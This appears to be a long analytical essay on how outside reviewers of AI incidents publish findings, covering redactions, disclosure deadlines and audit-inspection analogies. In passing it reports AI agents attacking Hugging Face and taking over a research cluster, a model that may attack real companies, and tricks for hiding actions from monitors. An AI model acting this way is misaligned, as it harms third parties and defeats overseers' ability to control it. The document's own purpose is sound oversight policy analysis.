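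California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce more evidence sooner. California sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To prove that, the state would need to find out what OpenAI knew and when, which METR's agreement left out. It could request staff messages from around the June 27 alert and records of who knew about the message boards in May. It could question under oath the people who decided to run the tests without the protections OpenAI uses in its public products. It could also ask about the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

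OpenAI can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, and a judge would decide. The company will probably claim privilege over parts of its internal investigation. The Capital One ruling does not bind a California court, but it suggests that the claim would be weak for any report OpenAI would have needed anyway to repair its systems. OpenAI has also published a 38-page technical report, so it would be hard to argue that the basic facts are confidential.

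The state could also demand METR's private report from OpenAI, or subpoena METR's notes. METR might then become a witness against a company that had invited it in, and some other developers might decide that inviting outside reviewers is too dangerous. This is a good argument for protecting reviewers' interviews by law, but a weak one for protecting transcripts, because the state could request those from OpenAI whether or not METR had read them.

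The public may see little of this evidence, because a protective order would probably cover most of it, at least at first. Courts are much more reluctant to keep documents secret once the parties rely on them at trial or in motions that could decide the case, so the important passages may eventually become public. A settlement could prevent that, but it could also give outsiders a lasting right of access, as the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook did by requiring an independent assessor to examine the company's privacy practices for 20 years.

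## What reviewers may publish, and when

Under the AI laws in force in 2026, officials can obtain some of a developer's records, but an outside reviewer has no right to publish what it learns. The contract determines what it may publish. Most reviewers write a full report for the developer and a shorter one for the public, and the developer has the most say over what is left out. Contracts vary widely in what the reviewer may tell readers about the omissions.

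### The private report and the public one

METR used this form for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. It wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which pieces of its non-public evidence METR disclosed. The companies had no editorial control over the rest. METR included the same kind of redaction statement it later used in the Hugging Face review.

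A private report can describe a weakness precisely enough for the developer to fix it, and it lets four rivals take part without reading one another's secrets. It also records what the reviewer thought before any redactions. The reviewer could publish a hash of the private report alongside the public version, so that if a court releases the full text, readers can check that nobody has revised it.

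Some removals matter little to readers. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public text. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

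Private exchanges can also change the developer's own report before the public sees it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote its first "sabotage risk report", which argued that its Claude Opus 4 models were very unlikely to take actions that contribute to a catastrophe. An early draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published review had 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. The revisions improved the report, but readers could not see how weak the first version had been.

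METR dealt with this problem when it reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. On March 12, 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the draft Anthropic shared on February 11 and one of the version revised in response. The second review lists the nine objections that METR had dropped. In May, METR also published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and advised readers to refer to the original.

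The May review is good evidence that Anthropic lets reviewers publish criticism. METR wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The review's timing also affected METR's verdict. On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. By May people had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no public reports of it automating a key field, so METR agreed. A February review might have ended in open disagreement. Waiting gave METR better evidence, but a review published months after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

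### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the 2025 report, and METR used the same four tests again in March 2026:

- scope: what kind of information the developer removed, and how much;
- justification: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the developer gave in public;
- balance: whether the removals strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
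- materiality: whether any removal bears on a point where the reviewer substantially disagrees with the report.

Anthropic removed only five passages from the Opus 4.6 report and gave a reason for each in a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four and public safety for one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the four intellectual property labels as appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security reasons". These corrections are small, but they matter because readers have only the label to judge by. "Commercially sensitive" is also a much broader category than intellectual property, since it covers almost any bad news about a product.

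METR thought that, on balance, publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and do little to help the public understand the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR did not identify the passage, and the tests gave it no power to make Anthropic release anything. METR also wrote that the removed text had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

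The tests had more effect in 2025. Anthropic had removed details of how much more capable Opus 4 was likely to be than its predecessor, and of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered these the only material redactions and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. The numbers stayed private, which METR thought was right.

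As worded, the materiality test is too narrow because it covers only points where the reviewer disagrees with the developer. If a reviewer agrees with a claim because of something in a redacted passage, the redaction is not material under this test, even though readers can't check the agreement. METR avoided this in 2025 by naming the redactions that were material to its assessment as a whole, and other reviewers should do the same.

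The tests also apply only to passages that the developer wrote and then removed. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and some answers led METR to drop or soften its objections. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A human check of that 4% largely reassured METR. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out of the report.

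METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no redactions to comment on, but the section it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. A developer can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the document. Reviewers should therefore apply the four tests to all the private evidence they relied on.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's own text in March 2026 and could have vetoed its publication. METR made only one change, rewording a minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that its review was under way, which is a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

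### When the best evidence stays private

The redactions were far heavier in METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic is developing AI. METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the report's text as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

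METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research.

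METR could publish the benchmark evidence more fully than the rest. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, such as a shortage of computing power or data, so readers could not follow it. METR had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. For anyone worried about runaway progress, this is probably the most important question in the report, and the one where an outsider would most want to see the reasoning.

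METR made full use of its right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Its summary of the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, refers readers to a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR conceded that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

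Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy on scaling up its models, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

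This argument for secrecy is better than most because it would hold even if Anthropic did not care about losing business to rivals. But it justifies hiding methods more easily than hiding measurements. Rivals could already learn from the public version that AI had probably contributed a great deal to a doubling of Anthropic's pace, which is reason enough to try the same thing. It is less clear what they would gain from, say, a rough account of how much each possible bottleneck mattered.

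The objection that outsiders can't check the result is also strong. When evidence is missing, readers guess at it. thezvi thought METR was implying that the private evidence made a stronger case than METR could publish, whereas METR described much of that evidence as ambiguous. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If so, outsiders would need the missing evidence to judge whether Anthropic is following its own rules.

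METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". None of the four tests directly covers this problem, but a fifth could check whether the public version leaves readers with a different impression from the private one.

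More people could check the evidence without the public seeing it. thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second evaluator could read the 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and publish a short statement on whether the pages support METR's conclusions. Rivals would learn almost nothing from that statement, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgment.

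### Who controls the text

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of October 5. By October 8 Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

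Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

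A right to approve a report is in effect a right to block it. New firms do make mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to get them corrected. Requiring approval also restricts the evaluators whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge. The rule could matter soon, since Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings.

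Even under Anthropic's terms for established evaluators, METR's evidence did not stay in the November report. A reviewer can have full control of its conclusions and still be unable to support them in public. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings. A contract that follows the letter also needs to specify what happens to the evidence.

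Apollo Research's published terms with OpenAI, from November, are the most specific so far. OpenAI may not redact something merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo has the right to explain how any redaction affects its findings.

The ban on redacting unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce by itself, because an unfavourable finding about a developer usually rests on non-public facts, and the developer can cite confidentiality as the reason for redacting it. If Apollo found that a monitor had missed half of the dangerous actions in a test, OpenAI could remove the figure by arguing that it would help people evade the monitor, and might well be right. Apollo's right to explain would then matter more, since it could tell readers that the missing number was central to its doubts about the monitor. METR and Redwood had no such right in their summer test of OpenAI's monitoring.

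Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation for anything it learns only from staff. This rule works badly for the facts a company least wants to confirm. If an employee says that a manager ignored a warning, and no message records it, OpenAI can decline to attest. Apollo can report the refusal, which may make readers suspicious but doesn't tell them whether the employee was right.

### How security researchers use deadlines

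None of these terms sets a date by which the public must learn anything. Software security researchers have long set such dates through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software (the vendor) and sets a date for publication. The vendor writes a fix, users install it, and the researcher then publishes the details. The researcher normally publishes on that date even if the vendor has not finished.

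Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. If not, it publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor has a fix nearly ready. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. In July 2025 the team also began announcing the vendor, product, report date and deadline within a week of each report, without technical details.

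CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and vendors, publishes details of a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It can move the date, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or if fixing it means changing a technical standard.

Supporters of deadlines argue that without one, a vendor can ignore a flaw indefinitely while criminals may find it. The evidence mostly supports them. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix its findings in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, although other factors may also have contributed.

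Critics reply that publishing before a fix is ready gives attackers instructions. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer. Google introduced the 14-day grace period the next month. A deadline probably protects users on average but can hurt them in a particular case, so a short grace period is a good compromise.

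Project Zero has made larger exceptions. In June 2017 it told chip makers about design flaws in their processors, now known as Meltdown and Spectre. Nobody could replace billions of chips, and software makers needed time to build partial defences, so the details stayed private for about seven months, until January 2018.

### How far a deadline suits an AI incident

Project Zero can set a publication deadline because it finds the flaws itself and owes the vendor no secrecy. An incident reviewer learns most of what it knows from the developer, under a contract, so it can publish on a fixed date only if the developer agreed to that at the start. It is better to negotiate the date early, because a developer that already knows the findings are embarrassing has little reason to accept one.

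Some findings are like software flaws. A trick for hiding actions from a monitor, for example, is dangerous until the developer closes the gap and fairly harmless afterwards, so a 90-day limit suits it. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on August 11, and METR's public account is dated October 22, 72 days later and within that limit.

A model's tendency to behave badly differs from a software flaw because the developer can't issue a patch that reliably removes it. The developer can change the training and hope that the next model is better, but reviewers who wait for a fix before publishing could wait forever. Secrecy also protects users less than it does with a software flaw. A business that lets Claude Opus 4.7 work on its systems would benefit from knowing at once that the model may attack a real company when the names match. Attackers gain little from the same fact,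 unless the report includes a prompt that reliably triggers the behavior. The developer should withhold such a prompt, as it would an exploit.

For tendencies, the publication deadline should be counted from when the developer discovers the incident, whether or not there is a fix. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that this is feasible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, and METR's report appeared 37 days later, within even CERT/CC's limit. But a much shorter deadline would have done harm, because METR received most of its transcripts only on the last visit.

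Reviewers can avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by publishing in stages. The Decoder reported that when METR proposed independent investigations in July, it suggested that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one. Air accident investigators already work this way. Under international rules, they normally send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. If they take longer, they are supposed to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

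With an arrangement like this, the public would have known when to expect METR's findings on Anthropic's four break-ins. Anthropic disclosed the first three on July 30, so a 90-day limit would have expired on October 28. Under Project Zero's newest rule, the two sides could also have announced a due date without revealing any findings.

Deadlines work least well for trade secrets, since a training method does not become safe to publish after 90 days. Trade secrets do lose value, though, and details of how one model differed from its predecessor may matter very little to rivals once several later generations have come out. A contract could let the reviewer publish the full report after two years, unless the developer gives a neutral person a specific reason to keep a passage private. Instructions for making weapons should stay private indefinitely.

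Reviewers can also agree to publish a finding only if the developer fails to fix the problem by a deadline. US inspectors of audit firms publish certain criticisms only if the firm has not dealt with them within a year. An AI developer might accept the same arrangement for weaknesses in its safeguards. This would give it a strong reason to fix them on time, though the reviewer would have to check the fixes.

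In each of eight reviews by METR and Apollo, the developer could remove confidential information, but what the reviewers were allowed to tell readers about the removals ranged from nothing to a full explanation.

| Review | Developer's control over the public text | What the reviewer could tell readers about removals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Approval of the whole text | Which kinds of detail were missing | Small removals, with no effect on the conclusions |
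| Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Review, informally limited to confidential information | Whether Anthropic had changed the text | No changes, but the assurance checklist answers stayed private |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report, March 2026 | Redaction and a veto over publication | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything | One minor objection reworded |
| Four companies' internal agents, May 2026 | Approval of non-public evidence | Whether anything important was missing | Important gaps noted in the text |
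| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, and a limit of thirty quotations of raw reasoning | Whether anything important was missing | Notes on many removals, some of them vague |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | Redaction of the public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's consent | Broad summary, with the extent of the removals unknown |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI development, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether the findings depended on removed evidence | Most of the most informative evidence missing |
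| Apollo's work inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect the findings | Under way |

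## Financial audit: confidential working papers and inspection of the auditor

Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic had to trust METR's judgment because they could not see most of its evidence. Shareholders are in much the same position. A company whose shares trade in the United States must publish its accounts with a short opinion from an outside accounting firm, the auditor, on whether the accounts are fair. The evidence behind the opinion, such as invoices, contracts and letters from banks, stays private. Investors accept this partly because they can sue the auditor and partly because a public body has inspected audit firms since the early 2000s.

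### The opinion and the papers behind it

Auditors test samples of a company's transactions, for example by picking invoices and asking the customers whether they really owe the money. They can ask for any record they consider relevant, and US rules forbid executives to mislead them. But their strongest leverage is that they can withhold an unqualified opinion, which states that they accept the accounts without reservation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (the Board, or PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, explains in *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) that certain filings must include such an opinion. If an auditor can't get the records it needs, it can't give one, and the company then fails to meet the requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. By contrast, OpenAI risked little more than an embarrassing sentence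 in METR's report when it first gave METR only a fraction of the relevant transcripts.

Auditors record their tests in working papers, which belong to the audit firm rather than the company. Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard for these papers, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from them what the team did, what it found and who did the work. If the team tested every 40th invoice starting with number 452, the papers must record this so that anyone can pick out the same invoices. The team must also keep evidence that contradicts its conclusions and record disagreements among its members. If the papers don't show that a step took place, the auditor's word alone is not enough to prove it.

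An auditor has 14 days after releasing its report to close the file, down from 45. After that, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires the auditor to keep the file for at least seven years. The act also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation.

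Investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the accounts in the offering documents were seriously wrong, and the auditor must then prove that it investigated with reasonable care. Investors who relied on an ordinary annual report have a harder case, because they must show that the auditor deceived them knowingly or recklessly. Other parties can also sue, and in 2019 the audit firm PwC agreed to pay $335 million to settle a US agency's claim that it had negligently missed a fraud involving Colonial Bank. An auditor's best defence in such cases is its working papers, which are often also the best evidence against it.

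### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its accounts left out. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions. Until then, audit firms had largely reviewed one another. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Board as a nonprofit corporation overseen by the SEC. Listed companies fund the Board through a compulsory fee.

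To audit a listed company, a firm must register with the Board and consent to hand over any documents or testimony the Board requests. It must also make the same consent a condition of employment for its staff. A firm that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can lose its registration and therefore its right to audit listed companies.

The Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they send written comments and the firm can reply. The Board then decides whether to include the deficiency in its report.

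The published report describes each serious deficiency but refers to the company by a label such as "Issuer A". As a Board member explained in *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the law leaves the form of the reports mostly to the Board, which decided in its early days not to name companies. Anonymity makes it easier to publish the details of a bad audit, but it also means the company's shareholders don't learn that they relied on a bad audit.

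A serious deficiency means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been right, and inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files rather than the company's books. An inspector of AI reviewers would have the same difficulty. Someone who read all of METR's notes on the Hugging Face attack could judge whether METR's conclusions followed from the transcripts it received, but not whether OpenAI had left any out.

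Material that the Board gathers or prepares for an inspection is confidential, and people suing an auditor can't obtain it from the Board. They can still ask the audit firm for the original working papers. This is close to the American rule on hospital safety reports, which protects the later analysis but not the patient's record.

The second part of an inspection report covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, such as poor supervision of audit work. By law this part stays private if the firm deals with the criticisms to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. According to *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the Board's staff consider whether the firm has made a real change, whether the change addresses the criticism and is well designed, whether the firm has put it into practice, and whether it works. They expect more from a firm that keeps receiving the same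 criticism. A firm that disagrees with the Board's verdict has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. In 2024 the Board ruled on the remedies for 101 inspection reports and found about a third inadequate in at least one respect.

This threat is probably more effective than immediate publication, because a firm that has already been embarrassed has less to gain from a quick repair. But the Board can accept reasonable progress, so a criticism may stay private even if the firm has not fully solved the problem. Publication can also come late. According to *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the Board publishes criticisms when a firm has not taken meaningful enough steps within the 12 months. It issued that statement in October 2011, when it released criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008.

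### How often inspectors find fault

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the inspection results for the six largest US audit firms, which the PCAOB published in August. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The table gives the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency.

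| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Audits in general are probably better than the inspected ones, because inspectors favour risky audits. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, inspectors still found that auditors had often signed off without enough evidence.

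The Big Four's sudden improvement, from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, has attracted suspicion. George Kramer, a lawyer at the Board for 12 years, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that earlier progress pointed to a rate of 14 to 17%. He calculates that chance alone would produce EY's improvement about once in 6,000 times. He also notes that the Board dated its reports on KPMG and Deloitte May 21, but its report on EY July 22. Firms see a draft and can ask the Board to change it, so the Board may have dropped findings that its staff had proposed.

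Kramer admits this is speculation. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The low rate is also less surprising given that the Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters. But even if the Board removed nothing, confidentiality prevents it from showing this. Kramer suggests that Congress demand the draft findings, or that companies ask their auditors for them, since the firms are free to share them with a client's audit committee.

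The suspicion arises partly because the Board has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the Board's members and cut its budget. In August 2026 the Board was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it relaxed its new standard for firms' quality control (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

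Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the Board's chair, Jim Logothetis, plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems. This could catch problems that affect many audits at once, but a firm may describe its own system more favorably than its files warrant.

The Board still has its powers, though. On September 30 a federal court ruled for the Board against two anonymous auditors facing discipline (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the Board reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

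### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The Board also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. By 2022 more than 50 jurisdictions were complying with its requirements, according to the SEC, and only mainland China and Hong Kong were not. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the Board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls.

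China's government treated working papers as potential state secrets. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest audit firms for refusing to hand over papers on companies it suspected of fraud. The firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each and continued to audit companies with American investors.

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had fabricated about $300 million in sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became US law that December, required the SEC to ban a company's shares from US trading if a foreign government's position prevented the Board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's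 *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*.

On August 26, 2022, the Board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes three main provisions. The Board would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted working papers and could keep the information they needed. They could interview anyone involved in the audits. For certain personal data, the two sides agreed on view-only procedures, which let inspectors read the material but not take it away.

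The text of the agreement is not public, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, and the two governments described it differently. China's regulator emphasised that the papers would pass through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. Erica Williams, then the Board's chair, said the agreement gave complete access "on paper", as *China-Based Companies* (2022) reports, and that the Board would have to test it.

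More than 30 of the Board's staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong, examining audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. In December the Board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits reviewed, including all four of KPMG's. Williams called this unacceptable but said high deficiency rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. The sample was tiny, and the Board had concentrated on risky audits. In November 2023 the Board also fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because more than 1,000 staff in Hong Kong and hundreds more on the mainland had taken part in sharing answers to training tests.

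Access became possible when refusing it threatened the American capital that China's government wanted for Chinese companies. Earlier penalties had fallen on audit firms, which could not change Chinese law. The new law also had a clear trigger, because the Board decided each year whether it had complete access, and a promise of access was not enough. View-only handling let China protect personal data without removing anything from the papers.

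The threat did not work on every company. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their auditors' papers may well have been among the most sensitive. A law that banned the sale of an AI model unless reviewers had full access could fail in the same way, because the developer could keep the model for internal use. OpenAI, for example, had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Such a law would therefore work better if the ban covered everything the developer sells.

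### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Inspectors in Hong Kong relied on firms not knowing which audits would be inspected. In the United States, KPMG had already found out in advance which audits the Board had chosen.

Around 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they reviewed. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an official at the Board, who brought confidential documents with him and told his new colleagues which audits the Board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder followed him from the Board to KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the Board and wanted a job at KPMG, supplied more lists of planned inspections in 2016 and 2017.

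In 2016 KPMG used a list of audits chosen for inspection to secretly review its work on them again. It had already issued its opinions, but the 45-day period for closing the files had not ended, so staff could still improve the papers before inspectors saw them. In early 2017 a KPMG partner received a tip about one of her audits and reported it. The firm informed the authorities and dismissed five partners, including the head of its US audit practice.

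Prosecutors charged six people. David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, received a year and a day in prison, and Wada received nine months. Courts later vacated their convictions, after an appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, a penalty that also covered staff cheating on training exams.

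AI reviewers should therefore have the record sealed before they choose a sample. If the developer has already published the root hash of its transcripts, a leaked list of the ones a reviewer will read is much less useful, because the developer can't change them without detection. Reviewers should also keep the list from anyone hoping to work for the developer.

### What AI incident review could borrow

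A reviewer of AI incidents could adopt the rules on working papers now. It would record how it chose each sample, keep evidence that contradicts its conclusions, close the file two weeks after its report and store it for seven years. The main obstacle is physical access, because an auditor can take its papers away, whereas METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only on OpenAI's premises. A contract could place the reviewer's file with the custodian of the original record, in a form that the developer can't edit.

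A second organisation could then inspect METR's work by picking a few findings at random, reading the file under the same confidentiality terms, and reporting whether the evidence was sufficient. It could do this without naming the developer or publishing any secrets. A private period like the 12-month one would also suit weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, but it should be much shorter because the developer may replace the model within a year.

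Other parts of the audit system depend on agreed rules that AI review lacks. There are accounting rules on when a company may record a sale, for example, so an inspector can say that an auditor applied them wrongly. Nobody has comparable rules on how much evidence would establish why an agent attacked a website. Until such rules exist, an inspector of AI reviewers could check their reasoning and sampling but would have little basis for overruling their judgments.

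Audits also repeat every year, so a team that misses a false figure has another chance to catch it, and the company learns what its auditor will want. Incident reviewers start without this background each time, often with a developer that is still discovering what happened. Longer assignments inside companies, such as Apollo's at OpenAI, may help, since the reviewers will already know the systems when something goes wrong.

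Auditing is a licensed profession with a large workforce, and an accountant who cheats can lose the right to practise. Anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator, but few people have the necessary skills. A licence could keep out incompetent or overly deferential reviewers, but requirements set too early would probably reflect the habits of the few organisations already doing the work. AI evaluators should not yet face liability on the scale that auditors accept, because it would bankrupt a nonprofit like METR and leave the field to large accounting and consulting firms.

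Financial audit differs from AI incident review mainly in being compulsory. A listed company must have an audit, the auditor must register, and a registered firm must open its files to inspectors. The AI laws in force in 2026 impose no equivalent chain of duties, so a developer that dislikes a reviewer's terms can decline the review. Compulsion has limits, though, since companies choose and pay their own auditors, and KPMG cheated while subject to all of these rules.

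## How the party under review can capture its reviewer

Unlike a company's auditor, an AI incident reviewer can refuse all payment, but may still depend on the developer for the invitation, the questions, the data, the interviews, permission to publish and any future invitation. Each of these dependencies can lead to capture, in which the reviewer's work comes to serve the developer, even if both sides act in good faith. A reviewer who hopes to do useful work next year has decent reasons to give way on small points this year, and a developer can usually justify each request on grounds of security or confidentiality.

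### Choosing and paying

A developer that picks its own reviewer can pass over anyone likely to be harsh. OpenAI does not seem to have done this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi criticised the terms but thought all four were good picks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is in an awkward position, though. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is good evidence of independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a lot to lose from writing a hostile report. The main audience for Goodfire's findings will also be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

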